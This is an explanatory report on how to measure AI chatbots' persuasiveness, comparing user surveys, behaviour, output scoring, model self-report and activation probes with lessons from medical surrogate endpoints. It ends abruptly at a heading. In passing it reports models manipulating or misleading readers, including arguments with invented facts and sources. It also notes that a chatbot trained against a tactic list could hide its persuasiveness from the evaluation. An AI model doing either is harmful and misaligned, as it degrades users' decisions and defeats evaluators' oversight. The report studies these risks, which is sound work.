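# Evaluating AI persuasiveness: model internals, self-report and behavioural measures compared

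## What is being predicted, and the kinds of evidence available

The persuasiveness of an AI system is the extent to which what it writes changes what people believe or do. Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot that people will ask about diets, savings and elections. The company must predict whether those conversations will change users' beliefs or actions, and how many users will be affected. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice take on a version of this task, because the code lists harmful manipulation among the risks that providers of the most capable models commit to assess (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, 2026).

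The company wants to know the downstream effect, which is what users will believe or do in ordinary life after the conversation. Nobody can observe that before release. The company can pay a few thousand people to talk to the chatbot, or it can study the chatbot itself, but both methods give a surrogate measure, which is a measurement that is easier to obtain and stands in for the outcome that matters.

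### Persuasion, manipulation and persuasive effect

Much persuasion is unobjectionable. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as any influence on a belief or action that a person can in theory resist, which excludes coercion by threats. It distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's own decision-making. Deception is manipulation that creates a false belief, but people can also manipulate without deceiving, for example by playing on a friend's guilt to get a favour without saying anything untrue.

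El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to apply in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and shames the client about his body in the same session. If the client then exercises more, measuring the increase doesn't show which part of the coaching caused it. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, therefore call the change they measure in people "persuasive" efficacy, even though they are studying manipulation.

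People give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, and some would change their minds without any exposure to AI. The persuasive effect is therefore the average difference in a belief or action between people randomly assigned to a persuasive AI and people assigned to a control condition. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) recruited 5,198 people online. Some were randomly assigned to talk to a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition, while others watched a video on an unrelated subject. Immediately afterwards, support for the policy was about 13 percentage points higher in the chatbot group. The gap was about 5 points five weeks later, so a persuasive effect is hard to interpret without knowing when it was measured.

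A measured effect is also hard to interpret without knowing what the control group did. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, the control group also talked to an AI model, but about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats versus dogs. Any difference between the groups therefore comes from what the model argued, not from the experience of chatting with it. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group one-sided cards to read on the same topic the chatbot discussed, so they measured how much more the chatbot influenced people than the cards did. That difference could be small even if both had large effects.

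Propensity is how often a model tries to persuade or manipulate under given conditions, and efficacy is how much people change when it tries. Saying that a model "tries" need not imply anything about a mind. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) treat a text as a persuasion attempt if its apparent goal is to shape someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. They include failed attempts because an argument that doesn't persuade one reader may persuade another. They instructed their models to persuade, so their rates measure how often a model complies under that condition. How often the same model would start persuading unasked is a separate quantity, and probably the more important one for the company with a general-purpose chatbot.

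Akbulut and colleagues found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy, so counting attempts can't reliably replace the much more expensive work of recruiting people to measure efficacy.

### Five kinds of evidence

The company has five places to look.

| Evidence | Example | Whose property it records | Access needed | Human participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User self-report | Support for a policy, rated before and after a conversation | The user's | A working chatbot and people's answers | Yes |
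| User behaviour | A signature on a petition, a donation | The user's | A working chatbot and a record of what people do | Yes |
| Output measure | Share of replies that contain a manipulative tactic | The model's | The text of the replies, from logs or a paid interface | Not for the scoring, though people may be needed to hold the conversations or check the scorer |
| Model self-report | Questionnaire answers about its aims; written reasoning | The model's | A way to put questions to the model, or the text of its reasoning | No |
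| Internal measure | A score computed from the model's activations | That of whichever model processes the text | The model's weights, or the developer's cooperation | Not to compute the score, though its training labels may come from people |

The terms "self-report" and "behaviour" are ambiguous because each can refer to the user or the model. "Self-report found no persuasion" may mean that users said their opinions hadn't changed, or that the model, when asked, denied wanting to change them. "Behavioural testing found little manipulation" may mean that few users did what the chatbot steered them towards, or that few of its replies contained a manipulative tactic. A company could truthfully report that few replies contained such tactics even if many users did what the chatbot steered them towards. Evaluators can avoid the ambiguity by always specifying "user" or "model", as in "user self-report"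 or "model behaviour".

In many automated tests, one language model argues with a second, which simulates a user and rates its own belief. That rating is text from the second model, not a report from a person, though it is easy to mistake for one because it looks like a questionnaire answer.

One internal measure is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect some property from a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes to detect, among other things, whether the person targeted in a conversation had been persuaded. The activations came from Llama-3.2-3b, a small open-weight model from Meta, as it processed conversations it had not written. GPT-4o generated the training dialogues, and one of the two test sets consisted of people asking other people to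 give to charity. The researchers chose this arrangement for convenience and expect probes to be most useful on the model that is doing the persuading. In this study, the probes measured how persuasion in a transcript is reflected in the activations of a model processing it, which makes them closer to an efficient way of scoring text than to a view of the persuader's workings.

### From one conversation to a million

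None of the five kinds of evidence is yet an answer to the company's question, which concerns people in bulk. A piece of bookkeeping makes the connection:

people changed = conversations × share in which the model tries to persuade × effect per attempt

In an invented example, the chatbot holds 1,000,000 conversations, each with a different person, and tries to persuade in 2% of them, or 20,000. Each attempt raises the chance that the person ends up holding the belief in question by 5 percentage points, so the chatbot persuades 20,000 × 0.05 = 1,000 people. This is a net figure, which would be the same if the chatbot won over 1,200 people and put off 200 who would otherwise have agreed. The calculation also assumes that conversations without an attempt change nobody. A chatbot that tried in 20% of conversations, with an effect of half a percentage point per attempt, would also persuade a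 net 1,000 people, but the company would want to respond quite differently.

The first factor comes from usage records or a sales forecast, and none of the five kinds of evidence helps to estimate it. Output measures are the most direct evidence for the second, provided that the conversations they score resemble real use. Model self-report and internal measures may also help to estimate the second factor, but only once someone has shown that a stated aim, or a pattern in the activations, is correlated with actual attempts. For the third factor, the direct evidence is users' self-reports if the question is about beliefs and their behaviour if it is about actions, in both cases compared with a control group.

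Chen and colleagues made a calculation of this kind using some measured numbers. Following the political scientist John Zaller, they split persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. To estimate how many people would receive the message, they advertised on Meta, offering people a dollar to talk to their chatbot. The advertisement reached 8,253 users and led to 73 conversations in which the user made at least two statements, a rate of just under 1%. If 130 million American adults saw the same advertisement, that rate would yield about 1.1 million conversations, and an effect of 5 percentage points would produce about 57,000 votes. The calculation has no propensity factor because the researchers had told the chatbot to persuade every time.

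The estimate of 57,000 votes is fragile because it is based on counting a changed opinion on one policy as a vote and on assuming that people who answer an advertisement respond to the chatbot as paid survey-takers do. Had Chen and colleagues used the 13-point effect measured directly after the conversation, the total would have passed 140,000. Still, the calculation shows that a political campaign's main difficulty is getting people to talk to the chatbot at all. A company whose chatbot already has millions of users knows how many people talk to it, but not how often the model tries to persuade them.

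Measuring each factor separately and then multiplying them is safe only if the factors are independent, and there is evidence that they are not. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, found that AI conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support a cause, and changed actions mainly among people who did. The effect per attempt therefore depends on who is talking to the chatbot. It also depends on whether the chatbot is open about trying to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, found that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion, so open and concealed attempts should not be assigned the same effect.

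Propensity and efficacy can even pull against each other. In one of the tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran, fifteen models had to write paragraphs in support of false factual claims, and a simulated reader then answered a question about each claim. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead of supporting it in 64% of its paragraphs. Where it did argue as asked, it misled the reader 91% of the time, against 63% for the median model. A single score that counts a refusal as a failure makes such a model look weak, when the more accurate description is "able but mostly unwilling". (Some caution is due about the 91%, since the claims a model agrees to defend may be the easier ones to defend.)

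This can make a large difference to the total. Suppose that half of the invented million conversations are with people whom an attempt moves by 10 percentage points, and half are with people whom nothing moves. An experiment that exposed everyone to an attempt would report the average, 5 points. Propensity is 2% overall, as before. The model changes 2,000 people if it makes all its attempts on the first half and nobody if it makes them all on the second, but the formula gives 1,000 in both cases because the averages are the same. Multiplying separately for each group of users and adding up the results corrects the error, but this requires knowing both propensity and efficacy for each group, and published studies rarely report both for the same people.

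### Opinion ratings in 2024, and what followed

Researchers had already compared arguments by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with human ones on a few contested issues. *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, published by Anthropic in April 2024, tested whether each generation of models is more persuasive than the last. Participants rated a claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 7 (completely support), read an argument of about 250 words in its favour, and rated the claim again. The score was the second rating minus the first. The study had 3,832 participants and used 56 claims on topics where few people have settled views, such as ethical rules for space exploration. Human writers competing for a bonus wrote some of the arguments, and five of Anthropic's Claude models wrote the rest.

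Within each size class, newer models scored higher, and Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model, scored statistically no differently from the human writers. Anthropic used four prompts, and the one that allowed the model to make up facts and sources produced the most persuasive arguments. But most participants kept their original rating or raised it by one point.

The study's main weakness is its control. Anthropic had people read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and found almost no change in their ratings, which is evidence against careless answering as the source of the scores. But opinions about space ethics drift more easily than beliefs about ice, and measuring that drift would have required a randomly assigned group that rated the same claims without reading arguments for them. Chen and colleagues accept the before-and-after rating as a measure of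 actual effect, but object that Anthropic compared human and AI arguments across claims rather than within each claim, which could bias the comparison. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had tested single arguments rather than conversations, that it did not know whether anyone acted differently afterwards, and that when it tried using models as judges in place of people, their scores matched human judgements poorly.

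Later work has tried to fill most of these gaps. In the experiments described here, conversations have largely replaced single arguments, and *Just the Facts* keeps a one-message condition so that the two can be compared. Hackenburg and colleagues asked 14,779 British adults for their opinions and also recorded their actions. They counted a petition as signed only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and completed the process. In the first of their two experiments, a persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points over a conversation on a neutral topic.

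The standard of comparison has also risen. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 respondents and found that they outperformed such advertisements, with the Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. The human opponents have also become more skilled, from Anthropic's amateurs, who were competing for bonuses, to the specialists in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

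Evidence from the model's side is newer. Kowal and colleagues' counts of persuasion attempts and Jaipersaud and colleagues' probes both date from 2025. Model self-report has had less attention as a measure of persuasion. The closest benchmark in Akbulut and colleagues' survey is DeceptionBench, which examines the reasoning that models write out in deception tests.

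## How to test whether a measure predicts persuasive effect

A measure that stands in for an experiment on people, such as a count of persuasion attempts, is useful only if it gives roughly the same result as the experiment would. Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades. Trials that wait to see which patients die are slow and expensive, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size, which they call a surrogate endpoint.

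### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

People with a certain kind of irregular heartbeat have almost four times the usual risk of dying from heart complications, so cardiologists expected that suppressing the irregular beats after a heart attack would save lives. Fleming and DeMets (1996) report in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that the US Food and Drug Administration approved three drugs that suppressed the beats, and more than 200,000 Americans a year came to take them, although nobody had tested whether they prevented deaths. A randomised trial then showed that the drugs caused deaths. For two of them, the final count in Journal Watch (1991), a digest of medical research, was 63 deaths among 755 patients over an average of ten months, compared with 26 among 743 patients on a placebo.

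Irregular heartbeats predicted well which patients would die. But a drug's effect on the heartbeats did not predict its effect on deaths, which is what a doctor choosing a drug needs to know. Fleming and DeMets point out that a correlate of an outcome can fail as a surrogate for it because it is a by-product of the disease with no influence on the outcome, or because the treatment also affects the outcome by other routes. Either could happen with a chatbot. Its count of manipulative tactics might be high only because it writes long replies, or it might convince a user that a charity is worthwhile but annoy him so much that he gives nothing.

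Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, gave a strict definition of a surrogate as a measurement for which a test of the hypothesis that treatments do not differ is also a valid test of the hypothesis that they do not differ in the true outcome. His working criterion is that once we know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing which treatment they received does not help predict the outcome. Suppose the outcome is signing a petition and the proposed surrogate is a rating of support for the cause. Among people who give the same rating, those who talked to the chatbot should sign as often as those in the control group. If they sign more often, the rating does not capture the whole effect.

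This criterion is hard to satisfy, because failing to find a remaining difference does not prove that there is none. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) therefore uses several trials to estimate how well a surrogate predicts the true outcome. It calculates the treatment's effect on the surrogate and on the true outcome in each trial, then examines how strongly the two effects correlate across trials. If each trial is plotted as a point, the points for a good surrogate lie close to a line.

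A proxy measure of persuasiveness has to be tested across several randomised comparisons between a chatbot and a control condition, to see whether the comparisons with higher proxy scores also have larger persuasive effects. A drug trial can measure blood pressure in both the treatment and control groups, but a control group that reads a card or watches a video has no chatbot replies to score. For measures taken from the model, the evaluator therefore usually has to compare the persuasive effect with the score itself rather than with a difference in scores between groups.

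### Outcomes and effects

Suppose 30% of users donate to a charity after talking to model A, compared with 28% in its control group. For model B, the figures are 20% and 10%.

| | Donate after talking to the model | Donate in the control group | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 28% | 2 points |
| Model B | 20% | 10% | 10 points |

Model A ranks first by outcome but second to model B by effect. Perhaps the people who tested A were regular donors, most of whom would have given anyway. An easily collected measure that reflects generosity, such as the warmth of users' messages, could predict donations very well and still rank the two models in the wrong order.

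Researchers can rule this mistake out by randomly assigning people from one pool to A, B or a single control group. They then subtract the same control figure from both models' results, which cannot change the models' order. The mistake is possible when the models have different users, argue for different causes, or were studied at different times. It is also possible when an evaluator has only the logs of a released product, which record what users did but not what they would have done otherwise.

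Online platforms want to know how a change will affect users over six months but can usually test it for only a week or two, so they use short-term measures, called surrogates, to predict the long-term effect. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Participants generally preferred surrogates learned from experiments to those learned by observing users. Someone with plenty of free time is active this week and also in six months, whatever the platform does, so observation makes this week's activity look more influential than it is. Still, two organisations at the workshop reported that surrogates learned by observation led to much the same launch decisions as the long-term results. A measure that predicts outcomes may therefore predict effects as well, but evaluators need to check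 it against experiments.

### People, prompts and models

A measure can predict persuasive effect at three levels: between people in one condition, between prompts or strategies given to the same model, and between models. Medical statisticians distinguish association between patients from association between trials. For chatbots, it helps to split the trial level in two, because a company may be choosing between prompts for one model or between models.

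In another invented example, the easy-to-collect measure is the number of factual claims a chatbot makes per conversation, and 10% of the control group donates.

| Condition | Claims per conversation | Donate after the conversation | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, plain prompt | 4 | 16% | 6 points |
| Model X, prompt asking for evidence | 8 | 20% | 10 points |
| Model Y, plain prompt | 10 | 13% | 3 points |
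| Model Y, prompt asking for evidence | 14 | 17% | 7 points |

The measure correctly predicts the effect of changing the prompt, since asking for evidence adds four claims and four points of effect for both models. However, it ranks the models in the wrong order. Model Y averages 12 claims and an effect of 5 points, while model X averages 6 claims and an effect of 8 points, perhaps because X chooses claims that matter to the person it is talking to. A company using the measure to choose the less persuasive model would therefore choose X, the more persuasive one. An analyst who correlated claims with effects across all four conditions, without separating prompts from models, would get −0.06, which looks like no relationship.

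Suppose that within each condition, the users who heard the most claims were also the most likely to donate. The measure would then also predict which individuals donate, but this would be weak evidence of persuasion, because users who already care about the charity may ask more questions, hear more claims in reply, and donate as they would have done anyway. An evaluator cannot correlate a measure with the chatbot's effect on each person, because nobody can observe what the same person would have done without the chatbot. The evaluator can instead group people by something recorded before the conversation, such as past giving, and compare each group with the matching part of the control group.

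Results at different levels can conflict outside invented examples. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026), a study of how companies choose short-term measures, repeats an example from earlier work on online experiments. Users who click more also buy more, but filling a page with click-bait can raise clicks and lower purchases.

It is also much easier to establish that two measures agree across people than across trials. In the ovarian cancer trials that Buyse and colleagues analysed, the correlation between time to disease progression and time to death was about 0.94 after allowing for treatment. With over a thousand patients, the researchers could estimate it precisely. But they had only four trials, too few to compare effects between trials, so they treated the hospitals and clinics within the two larger trials as separate units. This gave them 50 units, some with as few as two patients.

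An evaluator who has tested only four models can do something similar by splitting the results by topic or prompt. This produces more data points, but it tests whether the measure predicts differences in persuasive effect between topics or prompts, and the measure may still fail to predict differences between models.

### What weakens an observed correlation

A good measure can look useless if the study testing it has few conditions, noisy effect estimates, or effects that are all similar in size.

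The number of conditions limits how precisely anyone can know the correlation. The statistician Ronald Fisher's method gives an approximate 95% interval for a correlation r observed across n conditions:

1. Transform the correlation: z = atanh(r), which equals ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).
2. Calculate the standard error: 1/√(n − 3).
3. Take z plus and minus 1.96 standard errors.
4. Transform both ends back with tanh.

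Suppose a study with ten conditions finds a correlation of 0.2 between a measure and persuasive effect. Fisher's z is then 0.203, with a standard error of 1/√7, or 0.378. The 95% interval for z runs from −0.538 to 0.944, which corresponds to correlations from −0.49 to 0.74. The measure might tend to rank conditions backwards, or it might predict persuasive effect quite well. A correlation of 0.74 would be higher than that of many surrogates in current medical use. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of cancer trials in which 52% of surrogates had effects that correlated with effects on survival at 0.7 or below.

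A finding of "no significant correlation" across ten conditions is weak evidence that a measure doesn't predict persuasive effect. With ten conditions, the observed correlation has to exceed about 0.63 for its 95% confidence interval to exclude zero. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would fail to detect it about two times in three. Adding participants doesn't help with this, because n is the number of conditions, and a study with 20,000 people and ten conditions still has an n of ten. These figures also assume that the conditions are independent. Five models, each tested with three prompts, make fifteen conditions, but whatever is peculiar to one model affects all three of its results. For a question about models, n is closer to five, and an observed correlation of zero across five models has an interval from −0.88 to 0.88.

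More participants do help with noise in the effect estimates. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, a paper by researchers at Google, show how noise in one of two correlated effects shrinks the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation ÷ √(1 + noise variance ÷ variance of the true effects)

They derived this for noise in the surrogate, but the same algebra applies to noise in the persuasive effect. With 1,000 people in the chatbot group, 1,000 in the control group and about 30% of people donating, the standard error of the effect is about 2 percentage points. If the true effects of different prompts also have a standard deviation of 2 points, the ratio inside the square root is 1, and a true correlation of 0.8 will appear, on average, as about 0.57. If the surrogate is equally noisy and its errors are independent of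 those in the effect, the correlation falls to 0.4. Fisher's interval does not correct for this, because it is an interval for the correlation between the noisy estimates.

By the same formula, the correlation falls further when the effects vary less, a problem statisticians call restriction of range. If the prompts' effects had a standard deviation of 6 points, the same 2-point error would reduce the correlation only from 0.8 to 0.76. The eight strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues compared all raised petition signing by between 16.2 and 23.7 points. This narrow range is one reason for caution about the near-zero correlation they found between effects on attitudes and effects on signing.

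Restriction of range often comes from how researchers choose what to test. Sigerson and colleagues note that companies usually stop ordinary experiments early when the effects are very large, so the experiments that last long enough to test a surrogate tend to have moderate effects. An evaluator who tests only released chatbots may have the same problem if developers have already removed the most manipulative behaviour. Adding one very weak old model would widen the range and probably raise the correlation, but the measure might still not distinguish current models from one another.

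### What can make a poor measure look good

Using the same participants for both measurements can make a treatment's effects on the two measures look correlated when they aren't. If one condition happens to receive unusually generous people, their ratings of the charity and their donations will both be high, even if the chatbot did nothing. Sigerson and colleagues describe a way to show this by randomly reshuffling who counts as treated in real experiments, so that no true effects remain. Measures that are correlated across participants will still appear to have strongly related effects.

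The simplest remedy is to split the participants in each condition into two random halves, then estimate the effect on the candidate measure from one half and the effect on the outcome from the other. Chance differences between participants then no longer produce an error shared by both estimates. Provenzano applied this method to 262 experiments at the online retailer Zalando, with 69 candidate measures. Ranking the measures by shared error gave much the same order as ranking them by their real agreement with the outcome (a rank correlation of 0.65). In simulations based on the same data, formulas that subtracted the shared error gave worse rankings, because they removed useful information and left most of the other noise in place. These results come from one company's shopping data, and Provenzano expects subtraction to do better with many more experiments. They suggest that an evaluator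 who only wants to pick the best of several measures may not need to correct for shared error, while one who wants to know how well a measure works should split the sample.

A high correlation is also not enough for a company to estimate how many people its chatbot will persuade. The company needs to know how many percentage points of persuasive effect go with a given increase in the score, and how far off such predictions usually are. Manyara and colleagues recommend leaving out one trial at a time and predicting its result from the others. An evaluator could do the same with models by leaving one out, predicting its persuasive effect from its score, and comparing the prediction with the experimental result.

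### When a measure stops working

Prentice emphasised that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to be one for drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, the number of factual claims might predict persuasive effect for chatbots that persuade with evidence, but not for those that persuade with flattery.

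A measure can also stop being predictive when people start using it as a target. A participant in a workshop reported by Sigerson and colleagues gave the example of a platform where activity after seven days predicts activity after sixty. A team could raise the seven-day figure by notifying every user on the seventh day, but this would not make users more likely to stay. Similarly, training a chatbot to avoid the tactics on an evaluator's list could lower its score without making it less persuasive, if it learns to use other tactics.

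### A checklist

These questions apply to any claim that a cheap measure predicts persuasion:

- Did the researchers compare the measure with a persuasive effect, using a randomised control group, or only with what users said or did afterwards?
- Does the measure predict between people, between prompts or between models, and is that the level at which the company has to decide?
- How many independent conditions are there at that level, and what is the Fisher interval?
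- How large are the standard errors of the effects compared with the differences between them, and do the effects cover the range that matters?
- Did the same participants supply both the measure and the outcome?
- Has anyone predicted the effect of a new model from its score and then checked the prediction?
- Does the new chatbot persuade in the same way as the ones in the study, and has its developer trained it to score well on the measure?

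## Asking users: opinions, intentions and ratings of persuasion

Most of what researchers know about AI persuasion comes from asking people questions. Evaluators can ask users what they think of a policy, what they intend to do about it, or how persuasive they found the chatbot. Studies often report all three as "persuasion", although some predict people's later behaviour much better than others.

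### The before-and-after survey

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a chatbot can raise support for a tax on sugary drinks. A careful version of the usual procedure has five steps:

1. Participants rate the tax from 0 (completely oppose) to 100 (completely support), along with several unrelated policies that help to hide the purpose of the study.
2. A computer randomly assigns each person to the persuasive condition or the control condition.
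3. People in the persuasive condition talk to the chatbot about the tax. People in the control condition talk to it for about as long about something else, such as gardening.
4. Everyone rates the tax again.
5. A month later, everyone rates it once more, with no further conversation.

In a hypothetical study with 500 people in each condition, both groups start at an average of 52. After the conversation, the persuasive group averages 61 and the control group 54. The persuasive group moved 9 points and the control group moved 2, so the persuasive effect is 7 points. A month later the averages are 57 and 54, so 3 of the 7 points remain.

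Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the evaluator could calculate the effect from the later ratings alone, but adjusting for the first rating makes the estimate more precise. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points and each condition has about 500 people, a comparison of the second ratings has a standard error of about 1.9 points. If people's first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first multiplies this error by √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6, reducing it to about 1.1 points. Without the first rating, the evaluator would need nearly 1,400 people in each condition to get the same precision.

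The first rating can influence the second, though, because someone who has just given a rating of 52 may repeat it to seem consistent. The evaluator can ask for the first rating a few days earlier, or omit it for a random half of the participants and see whether the effect differs between the two halves.

### Opinions, intentions and ratings of the persuader

An evaluator can ask users for their opinion of a policy ("What do you think of the tax?"), their intentions ("Will you sign a petition for it?") or a rating of the chatbot ("How persuasive was the chatbot?"). The evaluator can also ask the first two questions of a control group that chatted about an unrelated topic, such as gardening. The difference between the groups' answers is then the persuasive effect on opinion or intention. Ratings of the chatbot have no such baseline, because the control group had no persuader to rate.

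Ratings of the persuader also come in two forms, judgements of a message and judgements of its effect on oneself, such as "This ad makes me want to quit smoking". Baig (2021) hypothesises that the two are related but distinct. A smoker who agrees with that statement is estimating the advertisement's effect on her by comparing how she feels now with how she thinks she would have felt without it.

Reviews tend to pool these answers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The models may still have persuaded people, since they were compared with human persuaders and not with a control group.

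Of the 12 results, 10 fall under "attitude", one under intention and one under behaviour (whether people taking a quiz complied with the persuader). Two of the 10 attitude results are ratings of how effective people thought a message was, which Hölbling and colleagues used only when a study offered no measure closer to real change. The results varied far more than chance would explain, but with only one result each for intention and behaviour, no analysis could show how much of that variation came from the choice of question. The 0.02 figure is therefore mainly a finding about stated opinions, and about models no newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

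### From intention to behaviour

People who intend to do something are more likely to do it. McDermott (2016) cites an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and behaviour, so intention accounts for 28% of the variance in behaviour. But *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, a review of this research, points out that such a correlation doesn't show how much changing a person's intention changes their behaviour.

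In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) analysed 47 experiments in which people were randomly assigned to a treatment or a control condition, the treatment significantly strengthened intentions, and behaviour was then measured. On average, the treatments raised intention by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If 30% of a control group takes an action, an effect of 0.36 corresponds to about 45% of the treated group taking it. That is still a large change, but the effect on behaviour was only a little more than half the effect on intention.

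The figure of "a little more than half" can't reliably predict how much behaviour will change when intentions do. Webb and Sheeran included only experiments that had changed intentions, and some treatments may have changed behaviour in other ways, such as by teaching people how to do what they already wanted to do. The link between intentions and behaviour also varied with the kind of intervention and how researchers studied it. McDermott notes that a later meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau contrasts with Webb and Sheeran's. An evaluator whose chatbot raises the intention to donate should expect a smaller effect on donations, but can't say how much smaller without observing actual donations.

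Intention questions can overstate every message's effect and still rank the messages correctly. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared effect sizes within 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message, and found that the messages' relative effectiveness was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. If that holds for chatbots, a company choosing between two prompts could rely on opinion ratings, but it would still need behavioural evidence to predict how many people will act. It may not hold for chatbots, because Hackenburg and colleagues found a near-zero correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on petition signing, though this is only weak evidence against it.

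### Perceived and actual persuasiveness

Campaign designers often show draft messages to a sample of the audience and choose the one rated most persuasive. Support for this practice came from studies such as *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 results. After correcting for measurement error, it found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude, and concluded that the ratings are valuable for designing campaigns.

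But this correlation is across people, whereas a designer has to choose between messages. It may arise only because people who already agree with a message find it more convincing. The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe (2018) reviewed 151 pairs of messages and found that the higher-rated message was more effective in only 58% of pairs, which was not significantly better than chance. Across 35 studies, the average rank correlation between messages' ratings and their actual effects was about −0.05.

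Researchers who defend the ratings have published replies to O'Keefe's result. A leaderboard based on users' ratings of each chatbot's persuasiveness would still need its own validation against effects measured in randomised experiments before anyone relied on it.

*From Neural Responses to Population Behavior* (Falk, Berkman and Lieberman, 2012) tested whether smokers' brain activity or their stated opinions better predicted the success of three television campaigns for a telephone line that helps people quit. Smokers watched the advertisements in a brain scanner and judged how effective each campaign would be. Success was measured by comparing calls to the line in the month before and the month after each campaign's launch. Activity in one region of the medial prefrontal cortex, which earlier work had linked to changes in individuals' behaviour, predicted which campaigns would do better,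 while the smokers' judgements did not. With only three campaigns, a measure unrelated to their success would still rank them correctly one time in six, and a before-and-after count of calls is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. The study sometimes inspires work on measuring persuasion from a model's activations, but it scanned the recipients of the messages, so it provides no evidence that the persuader's internal state predicts anything.

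### A tutorial that lowered compliance and raised ratings

In one experiment, perceived persuasiveness and compliance moved in opposite directions. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a roughly 15-minute tutorial in which people play a language model going through training and learn, among other things, how it comes to write persuasive text. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then interacted with one of three persuasive agents based on ChatGPT. One asked for donations to Save the Children, one tried to extract money for no stated cause, and one helped people book a hotel while promoting certain hotels as "featured".

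| Agent | Complied, video group | Complied, tutorial group | Persuasiveness rating (1–7), video group | Persuasiveness rating (1–7), tutorial group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | 75.9% | 69.2% | 5.31 | 5.38 |
| Money for no cause | 32.4% | 26.2% | 4.65 | 4.98 |
| Hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% | 4.44 | 5.23 |
| All three | 59.4% | 48.2% | 4.85 | 5.21 |

Fan and colleagues found that the raw compliance rate was about 11 percentage points lower with the tutorial. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds and the agent they met, the tutorial multiplied the odds of complying by 0.58 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.99, p = .045). Odds are the number who comply divided by the number who don't, so a 42% fall in the odds doesn't mean that 42% fewer people were persuaded. Yet the tutorial group tended to rate the agents as more persuasive (p = .052), and the difference was clear for the hotel agent (p = .02).

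Within the study, people who rated their agent as more persuasive were also more likely to comply, but comparing the two groups' ratings would have given the wrong answer about which group complied more. The agents were the same in both groups, so the tutorial must have changed how people responded to them or how they used the scale. It may have taught people to recognise and discount persuasive techniques, or people who had just learned that AI can be persuasive may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

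Two other self-reports did no better. The tutorial group was hardly more likely to say they notice or can prevent AI's influence on them, and participants' overall ratings of their own AI literacy did not predict whether they complied. Most participants gave personal or practical reasons for their decisions. Of the 27 people in the video group who chose the promoted hotel, only three gave a reason that involved the AI. This is weak evidence of unnoticed influence because no group saw the hotels without the promotion, and some of the 27 might have chosen the same one anyway.

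The evidence for the tutorial is modest, because the overall result only just reaches significance and the effect is not significant for any of the three agents alone. Participants also knew that no real money would change hands. Among people in the tutorial group who agreed to donate, the median gift was $100, the maximum, which suggests that they were telling the researchers what they would like to do. The experiment is therefore closer to comparing two kinds of self-report than to comparing self-report with behaviour.

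### Asking people how much they changed

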